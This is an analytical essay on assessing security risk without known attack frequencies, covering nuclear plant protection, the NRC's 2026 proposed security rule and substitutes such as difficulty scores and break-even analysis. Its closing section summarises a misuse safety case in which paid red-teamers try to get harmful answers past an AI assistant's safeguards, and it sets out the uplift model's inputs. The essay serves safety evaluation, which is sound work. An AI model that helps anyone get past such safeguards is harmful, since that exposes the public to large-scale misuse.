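The last column adds up to 570, which is the expected harm if attackers try each method once. The expected harm from a single attempt is between 100 and 370, depending on the method the attackers choose. The total depends on how finely the analyst divides the list. If they split the armed assault into one from the north and one from the south, each with a 0.37 chance of success, the total rises to 940 although nothing at the site has changed. In an accident study, splitting a scenario also splits its frequency, so the total stays the same.

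Durán and colleagues go too far when they conclude that, because attackers choose between scenarios, attack likelihoods can never meet the mathematical conditions for adding up. Expected harm adds up correctly even when scenarios depend on one another, so a list of attack frequencies that reflected attackers' real choices would give a valid total. But nobody has such a list, and one that was accurate last year could be wrong after the site builds a new fence.

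An analyst can avoid adding scenarios together by reporting only the worst one, which here is 370 units per attempt. The manager of a single site may not need more, but the figure is less useful to someone responsible for many sites. A company with 50 sites like this one has the same worst case as a company with one, so closing 49 of them would not improve it. The company's yearly risk, however, might fall by 98 percent or hardly change, depending on whether the people who would have attacked the closed sites give up or attack the remaining one.

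### Weighing cost against benefit

Suppose that a successful attack on a plant would cost $10 billion, and that an upgrade costing $2 million a year would raise P_E from 0.90 to 0.95. The upgrade reduces the conditional risk, which is the expected loss per attempt, by $500 million, however often attempts occur. If they occur once in 100 years, the reduction is worth $5 million a year and the upgrade is worth buying. If they occur once in 10,000 years, it is worth $50,000 a year, and the owner pays $40 for every dollar of loss avoided.

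The owner can still choose between upgrades. If another upgrade at the same price would raise P_E only to 0.93 against the same attacker, the first is better at any attack frequency, as long as the two deter attackers equally well. But the owner can't work out when to stop buying upgrades. Regulators usually settle that by setting a standard, and each plant then looks for the cheapest way to meet it. This is workable, and it protects the guard force from an owner who would like to assume that attacks almost never happen. But whoever sets the standard still has to decide that a P_E of 0.95, say, is enough and that 0.99 would cost too much, without the estimate of attack frequency that would show whether that decision is reasonable.

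Comparing security with accident prevention is harder still, because accident analysis measures risk per year and security analysis measures it per attempt. Suppose a new backup pump would prevent one accident every 100,000 years, and the accident would do 1,000 units of harm. The pump prevents 0.01 units of harm a year. A security upgrade that lowers conditional risk from 100 to 50 prevents 50 units per attempt, so it does more good than the pump only if attempts come more often than once in 5,000 years.

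Portable pumps and generators can cool a reactor after an earthquake or a sabotage attempt, so an owner who counts only one of these benefits will undervalue them. Wyss allows that a rough attack frequency might be enough for a broad comparison of accident and sabotage risks. Alternatively, a regulator can set a separate standard for each. The plant still pays for guards and pumps out of the same revenue, so its spending on each implies some view of how the two risks compare, even if nobody has calculated it.

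### Deterrence, secrecy and recovery

The assumption that an attack occurs can also affect which measures analysts consider. Durán and colleagues warn that analysts who study where a hypothetical assault succeeds tend to look for ways to make that assault fail. These analysts may overlook measures that work before or after the assault, such as keeping attackers unsure of information they need for planning, or adding spare equipment so that a successful attack does less harm.

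The method gives no credit for deterrence or secrecy. Deterrence affects whether people attack, which the analyst has already assumed. Secrecy makes the weakest path harder to find, but the analyst has assumed that the attackers already know it. Spending money on either will usually not improve a site's score. Recovery is easier to include because it lowers conditional risk by reducing the consequence, C. Analysts leave it out only when they look at P_E alone.

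Lyman recounts the 9/11 Commission's finding that al-Qaeda operatives planning the September 2001 attacks considered a nuclear plant near New York as a target. They rejected it partly because they wrongly thought the airspace around it was protected. This belief helped protect the plant from an attack that its guards could not have stopped, and no calculation of P_E would have included that effect.

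The same episode is also a good reason to leave such beliefs out. The plotters could have discovered their mistake, and anyone who has read the Commission's report knows about it. A defender who counted on it would have been relying on luck. Assuming that the attacker is well informed avoids that danger, but it favours thicker doors over cheaper measures that might prevent more attacks, such as taking detailed site plans off a public website.

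### The threshold problem

A single P_E can also be a poor guide to which improvements are worth making. Suppose a site's defence has a breaking point, the largest team it can usually handle. P_E is 0.95 against teams up to that size and 0.10 against larger ones. The design basis threat (DBT) is a team of eight.

| Breaking point | P_E against the DBT of eight | P_E against a team of twelve |
|---|---|---|
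| 7 attackers | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 9 attackers | 0.95 | 0.10 |
| 15 attackers | 0.95 | 0.95 |

Raising the breaking point from seven to nine lifts the official P_E from 0.10 to 0.95. Raising it from nine to fifteen leaves P_E at 0.95, so by that measure the second upgrade looks like a waste of money. Yet it lets the site stop teams of ten to fifteen that would previously have won nine times in ten.

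Whether that verdict is right depends on the size of the teams that actually attack. Each upgrade adds 0.85 to the chance of stopping the teams it covers. If 10 percent of attempts involve eight or nine people and 20 percent involve ten to fifteen, the first upgrade stops an extra 8.5 percent of all attempts and the second stops an extra 17 percent. If those shares are 8 percent and 1 percent, the first stops an extra 6.8 percent and the second less than 1 percent. The site can rank the upgrades without knowing how often people attack, but it needs to know how common large teams are compared with small ones, which is also a judgement of likelihood.

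The same steep drop leaves a plant exposed to changes in the DBT. If the NRC raised it from eight attackers to ten, a site with a breaking point of nine would fall from 0.95 to 0.10 even though its defenses had not changed. A site with a breaking point of fifteen would keep its score. The NRC did enlarge the assumed attacking force after 2001. Durán and colleagues add that relying on one DBT can make the cost and performance of security systems highly sensitive to assumptions about the threat. Raising the breaking point above nine does not improve a plant's score until the DBT changes, and then the owner has to pay for the improvement in a hurry.

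Real defences probably weaken more gradually than this one. An analyst can also look for the drop by calculating P_E against teams of six, eight, ten and fifteen, which takes more work but doesn't require an attack frequency. The results would show the owner of the site with a breaking point of nine that it has almost no margin. A mock assault by eight people would not show this, because they would lose just as often at a site with a breaking point of fifteen. But the owner still can't tell from these results how much margin to pay for.

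### The judgement inside the design basis threat

Officials also have to decide that the DBT is eight people and not 80, which is the judgement behind "reasonable" in the NRC's phrase "reasonable hypothetical threat". Once they choose eight, the assessment gives full weight to an attack by eight people and leaves out an attack by 80. An analyst who estimated frequencies would get the same result by setting the frequency of the larger attack to zero.

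The NRC's treatment of aircraft shows that likelihood isn't the only consideration. In 2005 Congress told the agency to revise its DBTs and to consider factors that included suicide attacks, several coordinated teams, and attacks by water and air. The resulting rule, adopted in March 2007, covers attacks by several teams, vehicle bombs on land and water, and cyberattacks. It leaves out attacks by aircraft, although terrorists had killed nearly 3,000 people with hijacked airliners less than six years earlier.

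The NRC reasoned that stopping an aircraft would take military weapons, which no private security force could reasonably be expected to have, and that the job belonged to the armed forces and the aviation authorities. It did not claim that aircraft attacks were too unlikely to matter. A federal appeals court upheld the decision in 2009.

The DBT is therefore a judgement partly about attackers and partly about what a private company should have to stop. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in 2006 that NRC staff had removed some weapons from a draft DBT after the nuclear industry objected. Outsiders cannot easily tell whether a weapon is missing because attackers are unlikely to have it or because defending against it would be expensive.

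Dividing the work between companies and the government makes sense, since a power company can't run an air defence system. But it reduces risk only if someone handles the threats that companies don't. According to Lyman, the NRC has never required plants to defend themselves against jets or drones. A plant's P_E against the DBT would be the same whether the government protected it well against aircraft or not at all.

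Kuperman and Kirkham's *Protecting U.S. Nuclear Facilities from Terrorist Attack* (2013) criticised the government for assuming different attackers at sites that hold similar material. Bomb-grade uranium at a military site gets much stronger protection than the same kind of uranium at an NRC-licensed civilian research reactor. If thieves stole enough for a bomb, the harm would not depend on which agency had been responsible for the uranium.

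There could be good reasons for a difference. A research reactor may hold less uranium, or uranium in a form that is harder to use, and thieves may be less likely to choose it. An agency can cite the amount and form of the material without estimating likelihood, because they affect the consequences and difficulty of the theft. If its reason is that thieves would probably go elsewhere, it is relying on an estimate of likelihood and ought to say so.

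Similar inconsistencies exist within a single agency, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). Spent fuel that has cooled can be stored in heavy containers called dry casks. A company that stores casks under the general licence that comes with its reactor must protect them against the DBT, but a company with a separate licence for the storage site need not. In June 2026, the NRC (2026) proposed a rule that would let many sites with general licences switch to the weaker requirements, provided that the casks have their own protected area or the reactor has closed. The NRC argues that sabotage of dry casks would do much less harm than sabotage of a reactor, a reason that doesn't depend on attack frequency.

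### The June 2026 proposed rule

The same proposal would change security at reactors. It follows a May 2025 executive order in which President Trump told the NRC to revise its security rules to "reduce unnecessary burdens and be responsive to credible risks". "Credible" refers to likelihood, but the proposal would not change the DBT for sabotage or require plants to estimate how often attacks will occur. It would mainly change what the guards have to prevent.

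A plant's security must now protect against significant damage to the reactor core and sabotage of spent fuel. Under the proposal, it would have to prevent a release that exposes people to more than certain doses of radiation. The main reference value is 25 rem, five times a nuclear worker's yearly limit, received by someone at the plant's boundary during any two-hour period after the release begins. The regulation that contains this value describes it as a reference for evaluating plant designs, not as an acceptable emergency dose for the public.

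The NRC's proposal would not change the legal definition of radiological sabotage, which covers deliberate acts that could endanger the public through radiation. Lyman is therefore wrong about the legal definition when he says the NRC would no longer regard a deliberate meltdown as severe as the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island as radiological sabotage. But the proposal would add a definition of "target set" that depends on dose, and would also use dose to define the guards' task.

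Lyman is largely right about the proposed standard's practical effect. About half of the core melted at Three Mile Island, yet the NRC estimates that nobody outside the plant received more than 0.1 rem. That is 1/250 of the reference value, so guards who failed to prevent a similar meltdown could still have met the standard. In UCS's *US Nuclear Power Plant Vulnerability to Terrorism Exacerbated by Sweeping Proposed Changes* (2026), Lyman objects that the standard would tolerate attacks with even worse results than that accident, and it would, up to the dose limit. Dose also leaves out much of the cost, since the cleanup at Three Mile Island took 14 years and cost about $1 billion.

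No existing plant would have to change its defences. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission says today's reactors would satisfy the new standard by continuing to prevent core damage, although they could choose the new approach instead. Its main reason for the change is that "core damage" has little meaning for some new reactor designs, which may not have a conventional core. A dose limit can apply to any design and is closer to the harm the public cares about.

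A plant that chose the new approach would look for "achievable" target sets. A target set is achievable if attackers matching the DBT could destroy it and the plant could not then prevent a release above the limit in time. The plant can't assume in its analysis that the guards win. If it has no achievable target sets even without guards, alarms or action by its operators, it would be exempt from most physical protection requirements.

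This is a strong use of conditional reasoning. If the specified attackers can't cause a serious release even when nobody opposes them, it doesn't matter how often they try. But the result depends on who the specified attackers are. If nine people could destroy a target set but eight could not, that set would be unachievable under a design basis threat (DBT) of eight. The threshold problem could then affect whether the plant has any guards, as well as how it scores.

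The proposal would also remove the requirement for at least ten armed responders and let each plant work out how many it needs. With the NRC's approval, a plant could rely entirely on the police or other outside armed responders. UCS objects that police officers have other duties, may arrive late and lack the training to fight a well-armed team.

At the notional site with three sensors, guards needed 300 seconds to respond, and an alarm from the first sensor left them 420. If the site relied instead on police who needed 900 seconds, no sensor would give them enough time, and the probability of interruption would fall from 0.9 to zero. The owner would have to add eight minutes of delay for even the first sensor to give them enough time. The proposed rule requires enough delay for outside responders to arrive, so its effect on such a plant would depend on how realistically the owner and the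 NRC estimated the response time.

Guards would also practise less. Plants would hold two tactical drills a year instead of four. Each guard would take part in a full mock assault every three years instead of every year, though the plant would still hold at least one annually. The NRC says plants' mature training programmes have kept their guards effective. New plants have no such record, and the NRC asked the public whether these reductions should apply to them too. Other changes would tighten security, and UCS welcomed stronger protection against the theft of certain uranium fuels that many new reactors would use. The basic security rules for those fuels date from 1979.

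The NRC accepted comments on its proposed security rule until 27 July 2026. The executive order gave it 18 months, until late November 2026, to finish its new rules, according to Mondaq's *Ordering The Reform Of The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (Trump EO Tracker)*. The security rule does not appear to have been final by early November. FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD* reports that the NRC called a different rule, on reusing data from government reactor projects, its first major change to reactor regulations since the order. Another final rule, on licensing hearings, followed on 3 November, according to National Law Review's *Navigating Nuclear*.

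The Nuclear Regulatory Commission estimates that the whole proposal, which also covers drug testing and the handling of classified information, would save between $561 million and $1.01 billion over 30 years, depending on the rate used to discount future savings. Nearly all the savings would go to the industry. The lower total comes to about $45 million a year. In its summary of costs and benefits, the NRC gives no matching figure for any change in the risk of sabotage and states only that protection would remain adequate.

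Suppose, for illustration, that the changes raised the chance that an attack succeeds from 5 to 10 percent, and that a successful attack would cost $50 billion. The changes would then add $2.5 billion to the expected loss from each attempt. The savings would outweigh this added loss only if attempts on US plants came less often than about once in 55 years. The Electric Power Research Institute reasons that large-scale attacks in the United States occur less than once a year, which isn't enough to show whether attempts are that rare.

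## What can take the place of attack frequency?

Security analysts have proposed four main substitutes for a measured attack frequency. They can score how difficult an attack would be, work out how often attacks would have to happen for a security measure to pay for itself, model what attackers would choose to do, or ask experts for an estimate.

| Substitute | What the analyst needs | Decision it supports | How it fails |
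|---|---|---|---|
| Difficulty score | A list of attack scenarios and the people, tools and skills each one requires | Which weakness to fix first, at one site or across many | It can't show how much difficulty is enough |
| Break-even frequency | The measure's cost, its effect on the attackers' chance of success, and the loss in money | Whether to buy a particular measure | It gives no answer when plausible frequencies lie on both sides of the break-even point |
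| Attacker model | The attackers' aims, options and knowledge | How to divide protection between targets | The analyst may be wrong about the aims, and still has to supply the number of attackers |
| Expert estimate | Knowledgeable people and a structured way to question them | Adding up risks and comparing them with accidents | The ranges are wide, and almost no attacks occur to check them against |

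### Scoring difficulty

Researchers at Sandia National Laboratories developed Risk-Informed Management of Enterprise Security (RIMES), a method that replaces the probability of an attack with how difficult the attack would be. To calculate P_E, an assessor chooses an attacker and estimates how often they would fail. An assessor using RIMES instead sets the attacker's chance of success at a reasonably high level and estimates how capable they would have to be to achieve it. Durán and colleagues therefore describe each scenario by what happens, how difficult it is and what the consequences are.

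The assessor rates each scenario on 13 factors. Seven concern planning and preparation, such as the number of people, their training, their tools and any help from insiders. Six concern the attack itself, such as stealth, commitment and the complexity of the plan. Each factor has five levels. Level 1 means an ordinary person could manage it legally, within days and without special skills. Level 3 requires something like organised crime and months of training, and level 5 requires state support and years of training.

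*Security Risk Management of Small Modular Reactors* (Cipiti, Wyss and colleagues, 2013) treats each level as about three times as difficult as the one below. The five levels score 1, 3, 9, 27 and 81, and the assessor adds up the scores for the 13 factors, so totals can range from 13 to 1,053. For example, *Risk-Based Cost-Benefit Analysis for Security Assessment Problems* (Wyss, Hinton and colleagues, 2011) gave the 1995 Oklahoma City bombing a total of 21, with four factors (participants, training, tools and commitment) at level 2 and the other nine at level 1.

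Durán and colleagues instead number the levels from 0 to 4, square the scores, add them up and take the square root, which gives the length of a vector. The two rules can rank attacks differently. Suppose one attack needs a single factor at level 5 on Cipiti's scale and another needs six factors at level 3, with everything else at level 1. The first scores higher by Cipiti's rule (93 against 61) but lower by the vector rule (4.0 against 4.9). Cipiti and colleagues advise readers to give the totals little weight and look at all 13 ratings, which is sensible given how much the total depends on the rule.

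### Difficulty plotted against consequence

The assessor then plots every scenario on a chart, with difficulty along the bottom and consequence up the side. The most worrying scenarios are at the top left, where attacks are easy and do great harm. Suppose that a notional site has three:

| Scenario | Difficulty | Consequence (units of harm) |
|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 1,000 |
| B | 90 | 600 |
| C | 250 | 5,000 |

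If the manager raises B's difficulty to 300, the site may be no safer. Anyone who could have carried out B can probably carry out A, which is easier and does more harm, so the money should go to A first. But if the manager raises A's difficulty to 300, the easiest way to cause at least 600 units of harm is now B, at 90, so by that measure the site has improved only from 40 to 90. Raising A beyond 250 also achieves little, because C is then easier than A and does more harm. This is why Durán and colleagues tell analysts to check the "next easiest" attack before they choose a measure.

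The chart doesn't show whether to work on A or C first, since A is easier to carry out and C has worse consequences. Wyss and colleagues leave that choice to the decision maker's values.

The advice to ignore B also assumes that everyone finds A easier. An electrician who works at the plant might be able to carry out B alone but have no way to carry out A. For that person, B is the easiest attack, so fixing it would help. A single score per scenario hides such differences, although the 13 separate ratings may show them.

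A company with many sites can use the same chart to compare them. If successful attacks would do similar harm everywhere, the company finds the site that is easiest to attack and improves its security to match the others. It might refuse to pay for upgrades at a site whose weaknesses are moderate compared with those elsewhere. Durán and colleagues would allow an exception if credible attackers were known to be targeting that site, so likelihood still affects the decision when there is evidence of it.

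RIMES difficulty scores also reflect improvements that P_E usually does not. A score can rise when a site becomes able to stop a team larger than the design basis threat (DBT), because attackers would then need more people. It can also rise when the site hides information that attackers need, or when the police make certain tools harder to get without attracting attention.

### Spent fuel and small reactors

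Spent fuel may stay in dry storage for many decades, and nobody can forecast attackers over such a period. Durán and colleagues applied RIMES to this problem and rated sabotage as moderately to highly difficult and theft as very difficult. They had not yet estimated the radioactive releases, so these results cover the difficulty of an attack but not its consequences. Both matter, because a moderately difficult attack would deserve little attention if it released almost no radioactive material.

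Cost was part of the question for small modular reactors. They sell less electricity than large reactors, so a guard force of the usual size would take a larger share of their income. Cipiti and colleagues described a hypothetical plant, meant to be typical, with up to four 300-megawatt reactors and most of the critical equipment below ground. About six Sandia specialists in security, reactor design and related fields then rated 15 scenarios.

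Most attacks that would melt the core were difficult because the attackers had to disable several systems. One by outsiders was easier, but the team found a simple, inexpensive change to the building that would fix it. Some attacks that would only cost the owner money were easy. The team also concluded that core damage would always be possible if a group of outsiders got into the plant, which matters for designers who hope to do without guards. But under the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's 2026 proposal, a plant's exemption from most protection requirements would depend on the radiation dose outside, not on core damage alone.

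Cipiti and colleagues call the method repeatable because the specialists never disagreed by more than one level, and these disagreements usually had little effect on the total. But a disagreement between levels 4 and 5 on a single factor changes the total by 54 points, more than twice the score for Oklahoma City. The specialists also worked together as one team, which is a weak test of repeatability. Giving the same scenarios to two teams that had not met would be a better test.

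### Is difficulty a disguised likelihood?

Difficulty scores give partial information about likelihood. Durán and colleagues say that the levels broadly reflect what share of potential attackers could meet them, so a low score means that many people could carry out the attack, but it doesn't show how many would want to. The Oklahoma City bombing scored close to the minimum, and a similar attack would have been about as easy at thousands of other office buildings, almost all of which have never been bombed.

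Wyss and colleagues suggest that difficulty "may be a reasonable surrogate for attack likelihood", reasoning that people are more likely to choose the easier of two attacks with similar consequences. A manager who uses the scores to set priorities relies on that assumption. It is weaker than the assumptions needed to estimate attack frequency, and it is often reasonable, but it can fail when attackers care about something the consequence scale leaves out, such as a building's fame.

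Likelihood re-enters the analysis more plainly when the manager has to decide when to stop making attacks harder. Wyss suggests asking whether the easiest attacks are difficult enough to deter the attackers "we are concerned about". Somebody has to decide which attackers those are, and officials make much the same judgement when they write a design basis threat (DBT).

The scores still have the advantage of being more stable than attack frequencies. A new group forming overseas doesn't make a wall easier to breach. Cheap drones could make an attack easier at every site in the same year, but an assessor can observe that change without knowing anyone's intentions. Wallace and colleagues, who objected to a likelihood of one in a million for assaults on water systems, have adopted the same combination of scenario, difficulty and consequence for infrastructure in general. An assessor can't use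 either version to tell whether raising a score from 40 to 90 is worth $2 million.

### Break-even frequency

An analyst can answer questions about money by turning the calculation round. Instead of estimating the attack frequency, they work out how high it would have to be for a measure to be worth buying:

break-even frequency = yearly cost ÷ (reduction in the attackers' chance of success × loss from a successful attack)

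Suppose a measure costs $10 million a year and cuts the chance that an attempt succeeds from 0.3 to 0.1. If a successful attempt would cost $10 billion, the measure saves an average of 0.2 × $10 billion, or $2 billion, per attempt. It therefore breaks even at 0.005 attempts a year, or one every 200 years. The owner then only has to judge whether attempts are more frequent than that.

An upper limit on the frequency can be enough. In the earlier example of 100 plants with no serious attack in 40 years, the upper limit on the average rate was about one attack in 1,300 years. The measure is worth buying only if attacks are more frequent than one in 200 years, so it would not be worth buying at an average plant, whether the true rate is one in 10,000 years or one in 100,000. This holds even if the existing guards explain the lack of attacks, because the owner is considering adding to those guards,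 not replacing them. The Electric Power Research Institute's limit of one in 103 years would not settle the question, because the true rate could be above or below one in 200.

The break-even point depends on every other number in the formula. With a loss of $100 billion, it would be one attempt in 2,000 years. If instead the measure cut the chance of success only from 0.3 to 0.25, it would be one attempt in 50 years.

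Deterrence and threat shifting also change the break-even point, sometimes by different amounts for the owner and the country. If the measure made half the attackers give up, the break-even point would be one attempt in 250 years. If that half instead attacked a similar site where their chance of success was still 0.3, the owner's break-even point would still be one attempt in 250 years, but the country's would be one in 100 years. At one attempt in 150 years, the owner would be right to buy the measure even though the country would lose money on it.

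### Homeland security spending

The best-known use of this method is *Balancing the Risks, Benefits, and Costs of Homeland Security* (2011), by the political scientist John Mueller and the engineer Mark Stewart. It examines the extra $75 billion a year that US governments were spending on domestic security after September 2001, and assumes that this money reduced the risk by 45 percent. To justify its cost, the spending would then have had to protect against 1,667 attacks a year that would each have done $100 million of damage.

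Mueller and Stewart (2014), in *Evaluating Counterterrorism Spending*, raised the assumed reduction to 50 percent and asked how many attacks there would have to be each year if the country had no counterterrorism measures at all:

| Size of attack | Loss per attack | Attacks needed per year |
|---|---|---|
| Boston Marathon bombing, 2013 | $500 million | 300 |
| London bombings, 2005 | $5 billion | 30 |
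| September 2001 | $200 billion | 0.75 |
| Nuclear bomb at Grand Central Station, New York | $5 trillion | 0.03 |

For comparison, Mueller and Stewart counted 54 cases since September 2001 in which Islamist terrorists planned or carried out violence in the United States. Those terrorists killed 19 people in twelve years. Mueller and Stewart concluded that the extra spending was probably too high.

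Each row assumes that the money prevents only one kind of attack, but the benefits of preventing different kinds add up. Under the same assumptions, the spending pays for itself if the expected loss without any counterterrorism would be at least $150 billion a year. Ten attacks a year like the one in Boston, one like September 2001 every decade and a nuclear bomb in New York every century would together cost an average of $75 billion a year, half of what is needed. The nuclear bomb accounts for two thirds of that $75 billion.

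The argument therefore depends heavily on the rarest attack. Mueller and Stewart consider it very unlikely that terrorists could set off a nuclear bomb. In Bunn's 2006 example, the chance of a nuclear explosion somewhere in the world was 3.4 percent a year. Anyone who accepted that figure, expected the bomb to go off in New York, and believed that the spending halved the risk could justify the whole $75 billion on that basis alone. Break-even analysis shows that the two sides disagree about nuclear terrorism and not about pipe bombs, but it can't establish which side is right.

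Mueller and Stewart also assumed the reductions in risk rather than measuring them, choosing percentages that they thought were generous to the government. They calculated that the FBI's counterterrorism budget of $3 billion a year would pay for itself if it reduced the risk by 90 percent and there would otherwise be one attack like September 2001 every 60 years. If it reduced the risk by only 50 percent, there would have to be one about every 33 years, because the break-even interval is proportional to the assumed reduction. They accept that some people would find one in 60 years plausible, though others would treat September 2001 as an aberration.

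They also considered whether the measures had deterred many attacks that nobody heard about. They doubted it, because there were few plots in the months after September 2001, before most of the measures were in place, and because determined attackers could easily have found an unprotected target. The lack of early plots is good evidence against a large number of deterred attackers. The availability of other targets shows only that protecting one place may move an attack elsewhere, which can still be worth paying for if the attack would do less harm there.

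Mueller and Stewart also tried to infer a frequency from insurance. In 2009 the typical terrorism premium for a property worth $303 million was $9,541 a year. Dividing the premium by the value gives about one attack in 32,000 years, assuming that an attack destroys the whole property. If an average attack did a tenth of that damage, the same premium would imply one attack in 3,200 years. The federal government had also agreed to support the insurers after a large attack, so the premium may not have covered the full risk. And because the premium was for ordinary commercial property, it is little help in estimating how often a nuclear plant would be attacked.

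### Models of what attackers would choose

Unlike the previous two methods, an attacker model predicts how attackers will respond to a defence. The analyst describes what the attackers want, what they can do and what they know, then works out which option would serve them best. The analysis therefore produces the likelihood of each attack instead of taking it as an input.

A dispute over bioterrorism centred on the need for such models. The US Department of Homeland Security had built a tool to assess the risk that someone would deliberately release a dangerous germ or toxin. The tool used event trees, which are diagrams of how an attack might unfold, with a fixed probability for each branch. The committee that reviewed it in 2008 objected to the fixed probabilities. According to the National Academies' later account, the committee urged the department to model terrorists as intelligent people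 who observe US defences and pursue their own aims.

In an invented example, attackers can choose germ X, which would do 1,000 units of harm, or germ Y, which would do 600. Experts think there is a 70 percent chance that the attackers would choose X. The government has enough money to remove 500 units of harm in total, split between the two germs however it likes.

| Plan | Harm from X | Harm from Y | Expected harm with fixed probabilities | Harm if attackers choose the worse germ |
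|---|---|---|---|---|
| No new defence | 1,000 | 600 | 880 | 1,000 |
| Everything on X | 500 | 600 | 530 | 600 |
| 450 on X, 50 on Y | 550 | 550 | 550 | 550 |

The more even plan limits the harm to 550 units whichever germ the attackers choose. Putting everything on X looks best if the probabilities are fixed, but attackers who see that defence would switch to Y and do 600 units of harm.

For similar reasons, Brown and Cox objected that decisions based on conventional estimates do not hedge enough against the different probabilities that attackers may eventually act on. In the example, the 70 percent is what the government believes about the attackers before it spends the money, but the attackers act later, based on what they know by then. Experts could revise the 70 percent after each new defence, as Ezell and colleagues proposed. But a model can recalculate the attackers' choice for hundreds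 of possible plans, which is more than any panel of experts could review.

The even plan's limit of 550 also holds if the attackers are careless or badly informed and pick a germ at random. This is reassuring because research that Mueller and Stewart cite describes Islamist militants in the West as poor planners who often make mistakes. But the limit covers only the kinds of harm in the model. An attacker who wanted to frighten people more than to kill them might choose something the analyst left out.

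So far, the model predicts which attack someone would choose, but not how often anyone attacks. To include deterrence, the analyst has to give attackers the option of not attacking. Suppose they consider an attack worthwhile only if it does at least 580 units of harm. They would attack if the government put everything on X, but not if it chose the even plan. If they needed only 540 units, they would attack under either plan. The even plan looks much better in the first case, so the assessment depends on how much harm the attackers require. The analyst must still say how many such groups exist.

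Wyss doubts that game theory, the mathematics of choices that depend on what others choose, can handle real security problems. He argues that it runs into practical and mathematical trouble with several attackers and many targets, and that it is especially unsuited to rare attacks with extreme consequences because the uncertainties are so large. He and his colleagues were more hopeful in 2011. They suggested treating difficulty as a drawback for attackers and consequence as a benefit, and using the difference to assess how likely each scenario was.

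His later view has some merit. Osborn and Groth point out that attackers might hit a second target on the way to the first, on the way back or instead of it, and that each choice could change both the chance of success and the consequences. The number of options grows quickly, and the analyst needs to know how the attackers value every one. But these problems are worse for a model meant to forecast the next attack than for one meant to help someone avoid leaving an obvious gap. The 2016 committee likewise recommended using attacker models either as inputs to a risk assessment or as an additional view of the problem.

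### Estimates from experts

Calculating total risk per year, or comparing the risk of sabotage with that of accidents, still requires an attack frequency. The National Academies committees disagreed about whether anyone can estimate it well enough to be useful, but several groups have set out methods for doing so.

The Electric Power Research Institute starts from the national record of terrorism and narrows it down to one reactor. Its published reasoning gives only an upper limit, so an analyst who wants an estimate has to supply the intermediate numbers. Suppose one expert expects a large-scale attack somewhere in the United States every ten years and thinks one in 50 would be aimed at a nuclear plant. With 103 reactors, the average reactor would be attacked once in about 51,500 years. Another expert, who expects an attack every two years with one in five aimed at a nuclear plant, would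 get once in about 1,030 years. The two estimates differ by a factor of 50, though neither set of guesses is absurd.

Garrick and colleagues (2004) proposed a fuller version, in which intelligence analysts and other specialists first estimate the threats numerically. Each threat is then the starting point for analyzing the site's weaknesses, just as a broken pipe might be in an accident study.

Hirschberg and colleagues (2016) estimated the risk of terrorist attacks on energy facilities, including dams and nuclear plants. They based the probability of an attack on how attractive the target had been historically and how active terrorists were in the country, and the chance of success on the time, resources and knowledge required and the defences in place. They also estimated deaths, injuries and contaminated land. They acknowledged that analysts can assess accidents with more confidence than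 terrorists' motives, and their estimates varied considerably. Even so, they concluded that the risk from terrorism was not negligible compared with the risk from accidents at either dams or nuclear plants. An estimate can support a broad comparison like this even if it is far too rough to show which of two fences would reduce the risk more.

Some organisations ask experts for ratings instead of estimating frequencies. One such method, CARVER, comes from the US Office of Strategic Services, which used it to choose targets in occupied Europe during the Second World War. Planners rate each target on six factors, such as accessibility and vulnerability, and add up the ratings, which helps defenders see a site as an attacker might. But adding can give odd results when likelihood is one of the ratings. Mueller and Stewart report that the Department of Homeland Security often scored vulnerability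 and consequence together out of 80 and the likelihood of attack out of 20, and added the two. A target that scored 70 and 0 would then rank above one that scored 45 and 20, whereas multiplying the scores would rank the first target last because it had no chance of being attacked.

Averages of expert opinion also need care. Suppose that half of a panel expects one attempt on a plant in 100 years and the other half expects one in 10,000. The ordinary average of the two rates is about one in 198 years, just high enough to justify the $10 million measure that breaks even at one in 200. The geometric average is one in 1,000 years, ten times lower than the first rate and ten times higher than the second, and at that rate the measure would not be worth its cost. The ordinary average is the right one for calculating expected losses if the owner gives both halves of the panel equal weight, but it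 comes almost entirely from the half that expects more attacks. If the analyst reports both groups' estimates alongside the break-even point, the owner can see that the decision depends on whether to believe that half.

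## What do AI misuse safety cases assume about attempts today?

Most public arguments that an AI model is safe from misuse focus on what would happen if someone tried to misuse it, and give little or no evidence about how many people will try. The most detailed example includes an expected number of attempts, but experts have to estimate it using their judgement because none of the example's tests measures it.

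### From red-team hours to expected harm

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum et al., 2025) describes a hypothetical company whose AI assistant could help a novice cause large-scale harm if it had no safeguards. Since the company can't argue that the model is too weak to matter, it argues that, with safeguards, the assistant adds no more than a set amount of expected harm, which the company could measure in deaths or money per year.

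The reference attacker has little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000. An attempt means this person spends more than two weeks trying to cause large-scale harm by one particular route. Experts must separately judge that the assistant could not raise the risk above the limit in any other way, such as by helping professionals. These choices serve much the same purpose as a design basis threat.

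The company tests its safeguards by paying a red team to try to get past them. Specialists write a set of harmful requests that represents what a novice would ask for, and each red-team member tries to get useful answers. This produces a curve for each member that shows how many requests they had fulfilled after a given amount of time. Members earn a bonus for succeeding and hold no shares in the company. They can also start with the easiest requests, which a real novice could not always do. The company wants the red team to be better than the novices so that any error in the tests makes the safeguards look weaker than they are.

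Constant account bans would interrupt the testing, so the company tells members when it would have banned them and adds time to their score, based on a separate test of how long a ban would delay someone.

The company then needs to know whether the extra time is enough to matter. Clymer and colleagues use an "uplift model" to compare the time an attempt takes with the time people are willing to spend on it. If the safeguards add enough time, most novices will give up before they succeed.

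### The inputs to the uplift model

The model has seven inputs:

| Input | What it concerns | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| a, the expected number of attempts | Number of attempts | Expert judgement |
| T, how long people keep trying | Success given an attempt | Expert judgement |
| p_none(t), the chance of success after time t without the assistant | Success given an attempt | Expert judgement |
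| p_pre(t), the same chance with an assistant that has no safeguards | Success given an attempt | Expert judgement and capability tests |
| Q, how many harmful requests a novice makes per day to an assistant without safeguards | Success given an attempt | Expert judgement and capability tests |
| E(r), the time needed to get r requests past the safeguards | Success given an attempt | Red-team tests |
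| D, the expected damage from a successful attempt | Consequence | Expert judgement |

The risk in each situation is

R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

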